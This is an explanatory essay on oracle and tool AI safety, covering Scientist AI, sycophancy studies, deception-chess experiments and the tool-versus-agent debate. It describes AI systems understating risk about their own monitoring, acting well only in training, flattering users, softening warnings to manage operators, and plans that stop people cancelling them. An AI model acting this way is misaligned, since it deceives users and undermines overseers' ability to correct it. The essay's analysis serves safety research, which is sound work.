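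Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward a predictor for aiming to influence what its answers bring about, but it also doesn't directly remove that aim while the answers stay accurate. Bengio and colleagues reply that the aim becomes dangerous only when it makes the network depart from the posterior on many safety questions. Their objective penalises those departures, and their argument that such departures are rare applies whatever the cause. They also give the predictor no memory between questions, so it can't store a plan for later use.

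The penalty may be tiny, however. If safety questions make up 1 percent of the training score and the network answers one in 10,000 of them dishonestly, its errors affect a millionth of the score. A network could also coordinate its errors without memory by following a fixed rule, such as understating the risk whenever a question concerns its own monitoring. The reply therefore relies heavily on such networks being rare to begin with. Still, no part of the training favors them, which is an advantage over methods that reward results.

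### Knowledge the predictor does not express

A network might also know something that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of getting at such knowledge eliciting latent knowledge.

Scientist AI offers a partial answer because users can phrase questions about facts differently from questions about people's claims. The explainer must also state its reasons, and the predictor checks each one. If the explanation for a low risk estimate doesn't support that estimate, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training will penalise. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may therefore withhold knowledge, but it won't lie.

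The 2026 paper makes a more careful claim. It proves that if training converges to the posterior, confident answers the posterior doesn't support become vanishingly rare as training continues, though some may remain at any finite stage. The network could also encode beliefs that its explanations never express. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't solved this problem. They argue that hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors, so the question is again how large R and C are.

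### When an honest prediction is dangerous text

A predictor without goals can still reproduce the words of someone who has them. One way to get useful work from an ordinary language model is to describe a situation and have the model predict a document written in that situation, which safety researchers call conditioning a predictive model. For example, a regulator might supply the title page of a banking textbook from 2045 and ask for the first chapter.

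But an AI may have written that chapter. If the model assigns a 20 percent chance to hostile AIs writing such textbooks by 2045, about one in five of its predicted chapters should read like a hostile AI's work. Any of those chapters could contain advice designed to mislead the regulator, even though the model is only predicting accurately. She could ask for a textbook from 2015 instead, but if her request mentioned recent events, the model might infer that the date was false. She would also lose the future knowledge she wanted.

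Scientist AI reduces this risk by estimating whether statements are true, so the regulator can ask whether a proposed rule would prevent bank runs instead of asking what a future expert would write. The predictor would then treat a hostile author's claim as one more piece of testimony. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could also use the predictor as a language model, by asking it for the probability of each possible next word in a document, choosing one and repeating. This could reproduce the chapter, including whatever its imagined author had put in it. The scaffold would have to recognise the danger from the predictor's estimates of harm.

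### When several answers would come true

Scientist AI treats releasing an answer as an outside intervention, like giving a drug in a medical trial. The regulator can ask how likely the bank is to fail with and without a published forecast. The estimate without a forecast is the counterfactual oracle's answer, obtained without erasing any answers.

If she must publish one figure, the scaffold looks for a self-consistent answer. If there are several, it chooses among them using rules that its designers have written down and others can inspect. One such rule could be to choose the answer with the lowest predicted risk of a designated harm. In the newspaper example, the scaffold would then publish 10 percent rather than 90. If no answer is self-consistent, it can publish the one that comes closest.

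The whole system then steers events, because its designers have decided that a bank run is worse than no run. But that preference is written in readable code, and the predictor has no part in the choice. As with Heitzig's rule, the result depends on estimates of how people would react to unpublished figures, and nobody can check most of those estimates.

### What it would cost, and what LawZero has built

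Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training Scientist AI should cost about as much as training an ordinary model. It would use similar raw text and the same kinds of network and training methods, but with a different objective and relabelled data. Using it to check another model of equal ability would roughly double the computing bill for training, though Bengio thinks a specialised checker could be smaller. Answers that use the explainer would also take more computing to produce. If the explainer tried 20 explanations of five statements each, the predictor would have to estimate at least 100 probabilities for one answer.

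No one knows whether the predictor would be as capable as ordinary models. The 2026 paper argues that relabelling removes no information, so the predictor should in principle lose no ability, but it reports no experiments. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, notes that some critics doubt the theory will hold up in practice and others expect it to come too late to matter, though he does not name them. Bengio grants that nobody can guarantee the companies' current methods will fail, but he argues that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe justifies trying something different.

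LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. None of the three papers on its research page tests a trained Scientist AI predictor. Two set out the proposal, and the third reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy.

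Those results are relevant to hidden goals because some developers switch off parts of a network at random during training. A model that can detect this might learn to tell training from use and then behave well only in training. The experiments don't show any model doing so.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products would check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block those that seem too risky. Bengio expects early versions to be rough, and says the mathematics probably won't apply to them because they won't meet all its conditions. To win funding for a full-sized system, he wants to show that small models trained this way are more honest than ordinary models of the same size and no less capable.

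## Do these incentives show up in real AI systems?

No one can run an experiment on a superintelligent oracle, but chatbots already answer people's questions, and developers train many of them partly on human approval. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate program learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the program rates highly.

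This is close to rewarding an oracle for the answers its operators keep. The large difference is that the oracle's kept forecasts were still scored against what happened to the bank. No later outcome scores a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel, so approval is nearly the whole reward. A chatbot is also first trained to imitate human writing, and it may produce a flattering answer without comparing the rewards that different answers would get. Flattery from a chatbot is therefore good evidence of what people reward, but weak evidence that the system is working out how to win approval.

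### Flattery in chatbots

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it throughout the commercial assistants of the time, and found that people, and the programs trained to predict people's preferences, often rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied persuasion more directly. Training on human approval made their model no better at its tasks, but reviewers with limited time accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. The time limit is a fair stand-in for a gap in ability, since in both cases the reviewer can't check everything.

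*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies on the effects of flattery. The researchers gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or were considering. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. Two thousand of the items came from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the models still took the writer's side in 51 percent of them.

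They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one adjusted to be less sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger when participants read a single reply about an imagined dispute.

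In a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people rated the worse advice about 9 percent higher in quality. Because training combines many ratings, even a small preference is enough to push a model toward giving such advice.

The models in this study are from GPT-4o's generation, so the exact rates are weak evidence about assistants in use at the end of 2026. The result about readers should stay valid for longer, because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the advice.

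### Does rewarding approval cause it?

If approval training causes flattery, models should become more sycophantic when they go through it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, instruction training then shows it examples of good responses to requests, and preference training rewards it for responses that win approval.

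The researchers used three tests. In the first, the model answers maths or medical questions, and a simulated user objects to each correct answer with growing insistence, finally adding citations. The score is how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. In the second, the prompt describes a user's background and opinions, and the score is how often the model sides with that user on a two-option question. The third measures how far the model protects a user's self-image when giving personal advice.

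| Test | Model | Pre-training | Instruction training | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
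| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Most of the opinion-sharing and nearly all of the social flattery had appeared by the end of instruction training. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in each model that is associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly different training datasets activated it. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from instruction training.

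This makes it hard to cite chatbot flattery as proof of the theory that systems learn to give whatever answers training rewards. Reward may not be the only cause of flattery, and these models seem to have learned much of it by copying examples. But people chose those examples, so their approval may have influenced the models that way instead. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger system that spent much longer learning from reward could behave differently.

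The table also bears on automatic scoring, which was the best repair to the kept-answer scheme for forecasts. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finished their training with something a little like it, reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. That stage didn't make them less sycophantic overall. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8 percent of the time before it and 93.5 percent after, a bigger rise than preference training produced anywhere in the table. This is hardly a fair test of automatic scoring, because a reward for correct solutions doesn't cover what a model tells someone about politics. But it suggests that honesty learned on questions with checkable answers may not carry over to other questions.

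The exact figures may be unreliable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies two design flaws in one sycophancy benchmark, although the models it tested still gave way to objections of every strength.

### From flattery to softened warnings

The regulator wanted to know whether an oracle would report 5 percent when its own estimate was 30 percent, which is a narrower question than whether it flatters. A direct test would give a model the same evidence about a bank each time, vary only the cues about what its reader hoped to hear, and compare the forecasts.

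None of the studies above does quite that, though some of their results come near it. A model that tells someone they behaved well, when every available human judgement is that they didn't, is holding back bad news. The objection test resembles a regulator responding to an alarming figure with "that can't be right", and the final versions of the three open models abandoned correct answers at rates between 43 and 68 percent. An oracle like that wouldn't need to predict the staff's reaction, because it would revise its forecast after they complained. The experiment in which models advised on their own replacement also shows advice changing while the evidence stays the same, but the cause was the model's assigned role, not the reader's wishes.

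Cheng and colleagues tested two changes that might protect readers from flattery without repairing the model. They rewrote the replies in a neutral, machine-like tone, and they told some readers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Neither change significantly affected how far flattery swayed people's judgement. Readers who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more, which is a problem for oracles because their appeal is that they are supposed to be disinterested.

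Other researchers have tried to train sycophancy out of models that already have it, for instance with specially written examples or by adjusting only the parts of a network that seem responsible. Yang and colleagues argue for choosing better data from the beginning. That recommendation follows from their results, but they measured where sycophancy arises and didn't show that better data prevents it.

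Bengio and colleagues count sycophancy as a present-day example of misalignment, which seems right because the system steers its users somewhere its developers didn't intend. Studies of current chatbots don't show how a system would behave if it understood its readers well enough to choose among many ways of pleasing them. Researchers with many transcripts can easily spot the flattery in these studies, but they might mistake a more capable system's flattery for improved accuracy.

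### Chess advisers who may be lying

Another line of work is about whether people can use an adviser they don't trust, regardless of where its bad advice comes from. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and two colleagues, including Armstrong, (2020) proposed studying this with chess, where machines already play far better than people.

A player faces an opponent of equal strength, with advice from an AI much stronger than either. A random draw decides whether the AI's goal is for the player to win or lose. The player knows the odds of the draw but not the result. The odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it, so the player benefits from the advice only by telling some of the good from the bad.

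Suppose the player wins half of all games alone, 90 percent by obeying a friendly adviser and 5 percent by obeying a hostile one. If the adviser is friendly 40 percent of the time, blind obedience wins 39 percent of games. A player who wins more than 50 percent must be benefiting from the advice by judging it. The proposal is to train the player and both advisers together by self-play, then find how likely a friendly adviser must be for the player to keep listening. It would be a worse sign for oracles if the player stopped listening below 40 percent than if it kept listening down to 20 percent. Researchers could also vary the length of the messages, allow questions, or have a friendly and a hostile adviser argue in front of the player.

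Some cases have to be left out because advice is worth following blindly even when the adviser is probably an enemy. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser is friendly 15 percent of the time, the recommended door wins 15 percent of the time, while a random door wins 10 percent of the time. A player in a hopeless position faces much the same situation.

Miller and colleagues saw that the friendly adviser also has trouble being believed, because the best move can look bizarre to a person and a hostile adviser could say anything a friendly one could. So a friendly adviser may do better to recommend a weaker move that looks sound. This resembles the softened forecast, except that the adviser has no selfish reason to soften its advice and does so only because the person might not believe the truth.

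Volunteers on LessWrong tried a version of the game with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (2023), by the organiser, Zane, describes the first match. Alex, a weak club player, played against a computer program and took advice from three better players in a shared chat. Two of them were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but afterwards he thought one of the liars was 70 percent likely to be the honest adviser.

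That liar had spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust, but the computer's position collapsed before he could exploit it. He did attempt a small act of sabotage around move 21, when he talked Alex out of a strong-looking queen move by claiming the queen might be trapped. He thought he was making this up, but a chess engine later showed that the danger was real. Near the end, Alex rejected a pawn push that Zane, the honest adviser, believed would win, because a sacrifice looked suspicious. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have been less straightforward.

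The second game went badly for the player. He was new to chess, his advisers were much stronger than those in the first game, and time was short. Despite the honest adviser's protests, he followed one of the liars into a capture that lost his queen. Afterward he was sure that the adviser he had followed was lying, and once he learned that there were two liars, he identified the other too. Alex had won by judging the moves, despite misjudging the advisers. The beginner couldn't judge the moves, though he Judged the advisers fairly well, at least in hindsight.

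Zane organised only two games, and a player who was still learning the notation muddled one of them, so they can't settle much. They are weak evidence that advice quickly gets harder to check as the skill gap widens. In the second game, the honest adviser could no longer explain more than a move or two ahead and had to fall back on general principles, which a liar can cite just as easily.

A commenter suggested replacing all the participants with language models that have access to chess programs of different strengths, and part of the technology for that now exists. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a language model connected to a chess network that plays superbly but doesn't explain its moves. The combined model examines the positions that follow its best candidate moves, uses them to explain the current position, and learns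 from that explanation. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, well above that of any leading general-purpose model. The aim was to explain good moves, so a hostile adviser would need different training. But the volunteers had no adviser that could both find a superhuman move and argue for it in plain English.

A chess experiment could measure how much damage a hostile adviser can do and which precautions help. Even a perfect one couldn't measure how likely ordinary training is to produce such an adviser, since the designers gave the adviser in the game its goal of making the player lose. A chess player also learns within hours whether the advice was good, while someone who asks an oracle how to regulate a bank may wait years to find out and may never learn what the other advice would have led to.

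### Information that moved a market

The theory of performative prediction applies only when readers' reactions to a prediction change what happens. Hudson, and separately Krueger and colleagues, showed small programs learning to exploit their own influence, but in artificial worlds built to allow it. In the first week of December 2026, news about AI moved a real market.

On Wednesday 2 December, three US federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice the same day, referred to "a significant threat". Nobody named the affected algorithms. That night Matthew Prince, head of the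 internet company Cloudflare, told his followers to assume that the discoveries affected two of the most widely used families of encryption, one of which protects bitcoin payments.

Bitcoin was already falling when Prince posted, and afterward it dropped as much as 14 percent, from about $59,300 to near $50,900 by Thursday morning, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost about $200 billion in 24 hours.

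The companies did not comment until Saturday, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. It confirmed that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site CoinDesk, reports that bitcoin rose after the statement from a low of about $41,400 to $44,600. The Rupture Brief adds that the gain was gone by mid-afternoon. Most of the crash came before the statement, so the statement did not cause it.

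This was not a test of an oracle. The models found the weaknesses, but people at two companies and in the government decided what to disclose and when. No system issued a forecast, and none had a reward that depended on the price of bitcoin. Unlike a forecast of a bank run, the central claim couldn't help make itself true, because the weaknesses in the mathematics had always been there. The announcement could still change how much harm they do, since it pushed people to replace the old cryptography sooner. Both companies had planned to switch several years from now, but they moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

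It is also impossible to say how much of the fall the news caused. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that bitcoin had lost more than 40 percent since early September. Borrowing made the drop steeper. In one 24-hour period, exchanges closed out about $4.5 billion of bets made with borrowed money, more than four fifths of them on rising prices. Such forced sales lower the price, which forces more sales.

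The episode does offer evidence about how readers react to missing information. A few guarded sentences from official sources, with the important part left out, were enough to start people guessing, and some prominent people sounded certain of their guesses. This is a warning for oracle designs that rely on short answers or on refusing to answer. Leaving out the name of an algorithm may well have been right, since naming it could have helped attackers. But readers reacted to the omission as well as to the words, which is why the software around Scientist AI is supposed to estimate the effects of silence too.

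Sabin also warns that after several scares, fewer people may believe the next warning, even if it is accurate. In October, early warnings about bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused a similar panic, and the bugs proved much harder to exploit than people feared. Even if operators reset an oracle after each question, its readers will remember the last answer. An estimate of how depositors react to a forecast of 30 percent could therefore be right one year and badly wrong the next, and a self-consistent answer based on the old reactions would no longer come true.

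## When does an oracle stop being an oracle?

An oracle affects the world only through its answers. This definition covers a program that prints a bank's chance of failure for a regulator to consider, but it also covers a program whose printed instructions another computer carries out within a second. Three tests, which people often conflate when arguing about oracles, help to separate such cases. They examine what the system can physically do (the test of means), what its reward depends on (the test of reward), and what people or machines do with its answers (the test of use).

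*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency similarly, into the range of things a system can do, how far it pursues goals, and its intelligence. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, but a program fitted to data to tell cats from dogs has no such preference unless its designers arbitrarily give one class double weight. Bengio and his co-authors argue that dangerous agency needs all three properties. These are properties of the system itself, but an unchanged system can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another because its use depends on its surroundings.

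### Four designs compared

| Design | Means | What reward or training depends on | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for kept answers | Forecasts or free text | The answer's score and the operators' decision to keep it | Operators read every answer and use those they keep |
| Counterfactual oracle | Forecasts, or texts that a program can score | Accuracy when nobody reads the answer | Readers may do anything with the answers they see |
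| Low-bandwidth oracle | One item from a short list | How things turn out after people see the choice | People usually act on the choice |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities | Fit to fixed data and a fixed prior | Code decides what to release, and users or other programs do the rest |

Judged by how it is rewarded, the low-bandwidth oracle is an ordinary agent. It picks one of 32 options, people carry it out, and the result determines its reward. Its safety comes from having few possible answers and from confining its reward to one episode. Scientist AI can be asked about almost any statement and relies on its training for safety instead. A designer therefore needs to know which safeguard a system depends on. Letting a low-bandwidth oracle write free text would remove most of its protection, even though it would still only answer questions.

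None of the four designs controls how people use the answers. Random erasure, for instance, removes the counterfactual oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, but a reader can still feed the forecasts straight into a trading program.

### Reporting to operators or managing them

The reward for kept answers raises a harder question, because it depends partly on how the operators react. For the same bank, with its 30 percent risk of failure, the oracle gets the most reward by reporting about 26 percent to slightly nervous staff and just under 3 percent to frightened staff, so the difference comes entirely from how the staff react.

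Comparing the answers a chatbot gives to different readers from the same evidence would reveal softened warnings. The same comparison can therefore also distinguish reporting from managing. An honest adviser may use simpler words for a beginner than for an expert, but should give both the same probability.

The change from reporting to managing is gradual. When staff are slightly nervous, the oracle still gives higher risk figures for riskier banks. When they are frightened, it gives the same figure for banks with risks of 10, 30 and 40 percent, which mainly keeps the staff calm.

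An oracle could learn to understate the risk without any plan to calm anyone, because training might have favoured low numbers. If calmer people replaced the frightened staff, a system that worked out how its readers would react could become honest at once, while one with a trained habit would go on understating the risk.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit where Yudkowsky and others studied how to make superintelligence safe. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the institute had neglected a safer alternative, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

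On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by working out which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate working out an action from carrying it out. IBM's Watson, for example, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also just list its candidate answers with their scores. He distinguished tools from oracles, which he thought people usually imagined as AIs with goals of their own, locked in a box.

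Karnofsky's best argument compares a tool with an agent built to pursue human values. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched on such an agent, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof of its safety, because complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. With a tool, people could test a proposed goal on paper before giving it to any agent.

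He also answered the objection that a good adviser must gather information, which is a kind of action. A tool could treat its data as fixed and explain what further data it needed and why. People could approve these requests one at a time, then stop reviewing the kinds that had proved safe. This procedure is sensible, but it also shows how a tool could become an agent through a series of reasonable decisions.

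### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, focusing on the step where the tool explains itself. A map is easy to display, but if a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers might then require plans that people can understand, and the machine would have to choose among explanations by predicting how each would affect a reader.

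He used a commenter's example to show how such a rule can fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself in despair. The disease is gone, and the treatment cost nothing. This answer could score very well if the machine's score depends on the accuracy of its predictions and the success of its plan.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a superhuman planner would be as simple as Google Maps. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A machine that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own programs. He argued that building a tool safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, though he did not say that tools were a bad idea. In his view, the instruction to only make suggestions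 was "just more English" until someone turned it into mathematics.

Whether Karnofsky or Yudkowsky is right depends largely on how the system selects its explanation. Google Maps draws every route by a fixed method, so it doesn't choose the display for its effect on the driver. Karnofsky is right about systems like that, but Yudkowsky is right about systems that choose their words by predicting how readers will respond.

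Later AI gives both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky some support. A language model trained only to predict text has no goals in the sense used in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which is close to what Karnofsky expected. But a neural network has no obvious line of code where calculation ends and explanation begins. Developers also later trained chatbots on human approval, and the resulting flattery is a mild version of what worried Yudkowsky.

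### Muehlhauser's taxonomy

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, sorted the proposals by whether the system has goals. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, built on an earlier draft by Daniel Dewey. As pedrochaves and colleagues summarise it, a "true" oracle is an agent whose goal is to supply the information people ask for and do nothing else. The systems without goals fall into three kinds:

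- An advisor works out what people ought to do.
- A question-answerer computes the answer to a particular question.
- A predictor takes a body of data and gives probabilities for future data.

Muehlhauser argues that each type leads back to the problem it was supposed to avoid. A true oracle can have large effects even through a narrow channel, so its goals must fit human values completely. Anyone able to specify those values could build a safe general AI instead. An advisor needs the same knowledge of human values to say what people ought to do. A question-answerer becomes an advisor as soon as someone asks it for advice, and a predictor can influence people through its predictions.

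This is persuasive for open-ended advice. Suppose a system that answers questions but has no goals recommends a drug. It has no reason to hide a side effect, but it may leave one out because nobody asked about it. Ordinary drug trials would catch many such mistakes, as they do when people make them.

The argument is weaker for narrower questions. A counterfactual oracle can forecast a bank's failure without a description of human values, and a low-bandwidth oracle leaves much of the judgement to the people who write its list of possible answers. These designs have other problems, but they show that a useful oracle doesn't always need a complete account of what people want. *Superintelligence 15* notes that Bostrom considers even a calculator a narrow superintelligent oracle.

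### A plan that people carry out

How an oracle is used matters most when someone asks it for a plan. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical request to prevent human suffering, which an AI answers with two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases and makes people young and immortal. A person can easily choose between those descriptions, but real plans are longer and their effects are harder to see.

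Suppose the regulator asks an oracle how to keep ten weak banks from failing, and it prints 40 steps. At first her staff discuss each step and drop those they dislike. The results are good, so they ask for more ambitious plans. The staff carry out the new plans even though nobody in the office can follow the financial models behind them. Later they write a program that sends each step directly to the banks' computers. Finally, they have it send the results back to the oracle and request the next step.

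The oracle only ever prints text, and its reward need not have changed. By the test of means, it's the same system it was at the start. By the test of use, the important change came when the staff stopped understanding the steps, before they automated anything. They could still refuse a step, but they no longer had a basis for refusing. From then on, the oracle in effect chose the actions and the staff carried them out.

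Automation then takes away the time to notice mistakes. Suppose one step in 200 is harmful, and staff who understand the plan catch nine in ten of these. The chance that a harmful step gets through in a 40-step plan is 2 percent. If nobody understands the plan, the chance is 18 percent. If a program carries out 1,000 unchecked steps in a week, the chance is over 99 percent. These figures understate the risk of some plans, because steps that are harmless separately may do damage together.

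A plan can also contain power-seeking steps even when the oracle has no goals of its own. If the oracle looks for the plan most likely to save the banks, a plan that stops the regulator's deputy from cancelling it halfway may score higher than one that doesn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that asking Scientist AI for an action plan can bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even without a formal reward.

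### A predictor called in a loop

A system that only estimates probabilities can become part of an agent with very little extra code. A program could proceed as follows:

1. It lists some possible actions, such as lending to a bank, guaranteeing its deposits or doing nothing.
2. It asks the predictor how likely the bank is to survive after each one.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
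4. It adds the result to the next question and starts again.

If the estimates are 50 percent for the loan, 65 percent for the guarantee and 25 percent for doing nothing, the program issues the guarantee. The goal is in the third step, where the program selects the highest number, and not in the predictor. If someone changed "highest" to "lowest", the same honest estimates would help make banks fail.

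The loop also supplies much of what the predictor lacks. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, but the growing record of results serves as its memory. The record also gives the predictor more and more information about the situation it's being used in.

Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in this way, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work. They see an advantage in keeping agency outside the predictor, because people can read and audit a goal written in ordinary code, while a goal hidden in a network's parameters may go unnoticed. This helps when the goal is simple, but it helps less when the goal is "do what this customer would want", because the hard part, interpreting those words, then happens inside the predictor.

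They also recognise that the scaffold's usual precaution, withholding an answer, may not suit an agent. If an agent is halfway through moving a bank's accounts to a new system, stopping could be worse than continuing, so someone would have to choose a safe fallback for each situation.

The design is also easy to undermine later. A company running such a loop would collect records of which predictions led to successful actions. Training on them could improve its product but would violate consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose database searches and other tools, but would judge it by whether those choices made the current answer more accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous uses, but concedes that technical measures alone can't prevent them and calls for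 laws and treaties.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. The first is economic. A tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. If an employee needs two minutes to approve each action, 500 actions take nearly 17 hours. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A computer manages its own memory, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

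Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem should learn more than one that accepts whatever people supply. An adviser with only a bank's published accounts may never be able to tell whether the bank is hiding a loss, while an agent could request the ledger that shows it. This argument is stronger than the economic one because it suggests that agents could give better answers even to people who want only answers.

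In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described general intelligence as coming from a broad collection of AI services. He argued that the usual picture, a single mind pursuing its own goals, began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. With such a collection, a company could automate a great deal of work without building one system that pursues a goal across all of it.

Events have mostly supported Branwen's economic argument. By December 2026 the leading commercial models commonly work as agents, alone or in large teams. They write and run code, browse the web, send email and make purchases, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even LawZero's first planned products would check the actions of other companies' AI systems. These agents don't refute Drexler's picture, since many of them do limited jobs for particular users.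 But Karnofsky hoped that software would normally stop at a suggestion, and commercial AI no longer does.

The rewards for moving first are large. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. It also describes military rivalry and people's tendency to believe whatever suits their interests.

### Would a safe oracle help if others build agents?

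A safe oracle doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous. Suppose ten companies each run an independent 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 18 percent. If one company switches to a perfectly safe oracle, that chance falls only to about 17 percent. The company may also lose customers to its rivals, which would leave the most careful developer with the least influence.

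Karnofsky answered that this objection counts equally against safe agents. Someone who releases an agent to get ahead of competitors is already ignoring ordinary caution and is unlikely to wait for a difficult theory of how to make it safe. He concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A safe agent powerful enough to stop everyone else would avoid the objection, but he thought that trying to build one was more than 90 percent likely to end in disaster.

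An oracle could also reduce the danger from other companies' systems. If the remaining nine companies used it to check their agents, and this halved each one's risk, the overall risk would fall below 9 percent. Governments might find it easier to require such checks once someone had shown that they worked. But the companies would have to accept the cost and delay, and the checker would have to keep up with the agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* specifies that the checker must be at least as capable as the system it guards.

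Judged by how its answers are used, a checker of this kind is barely an oracle, because code acts on its estimate immediately, without a person reading it first. A mistaken estimate could block a loan that would have saved a bank. Each check can only allow or block an action, so the checker has as few ways to affect the world as a low-bandwidth oracle. But if most companies' agents ran behind the same checker, its errors could affect a large part of the economy at once.
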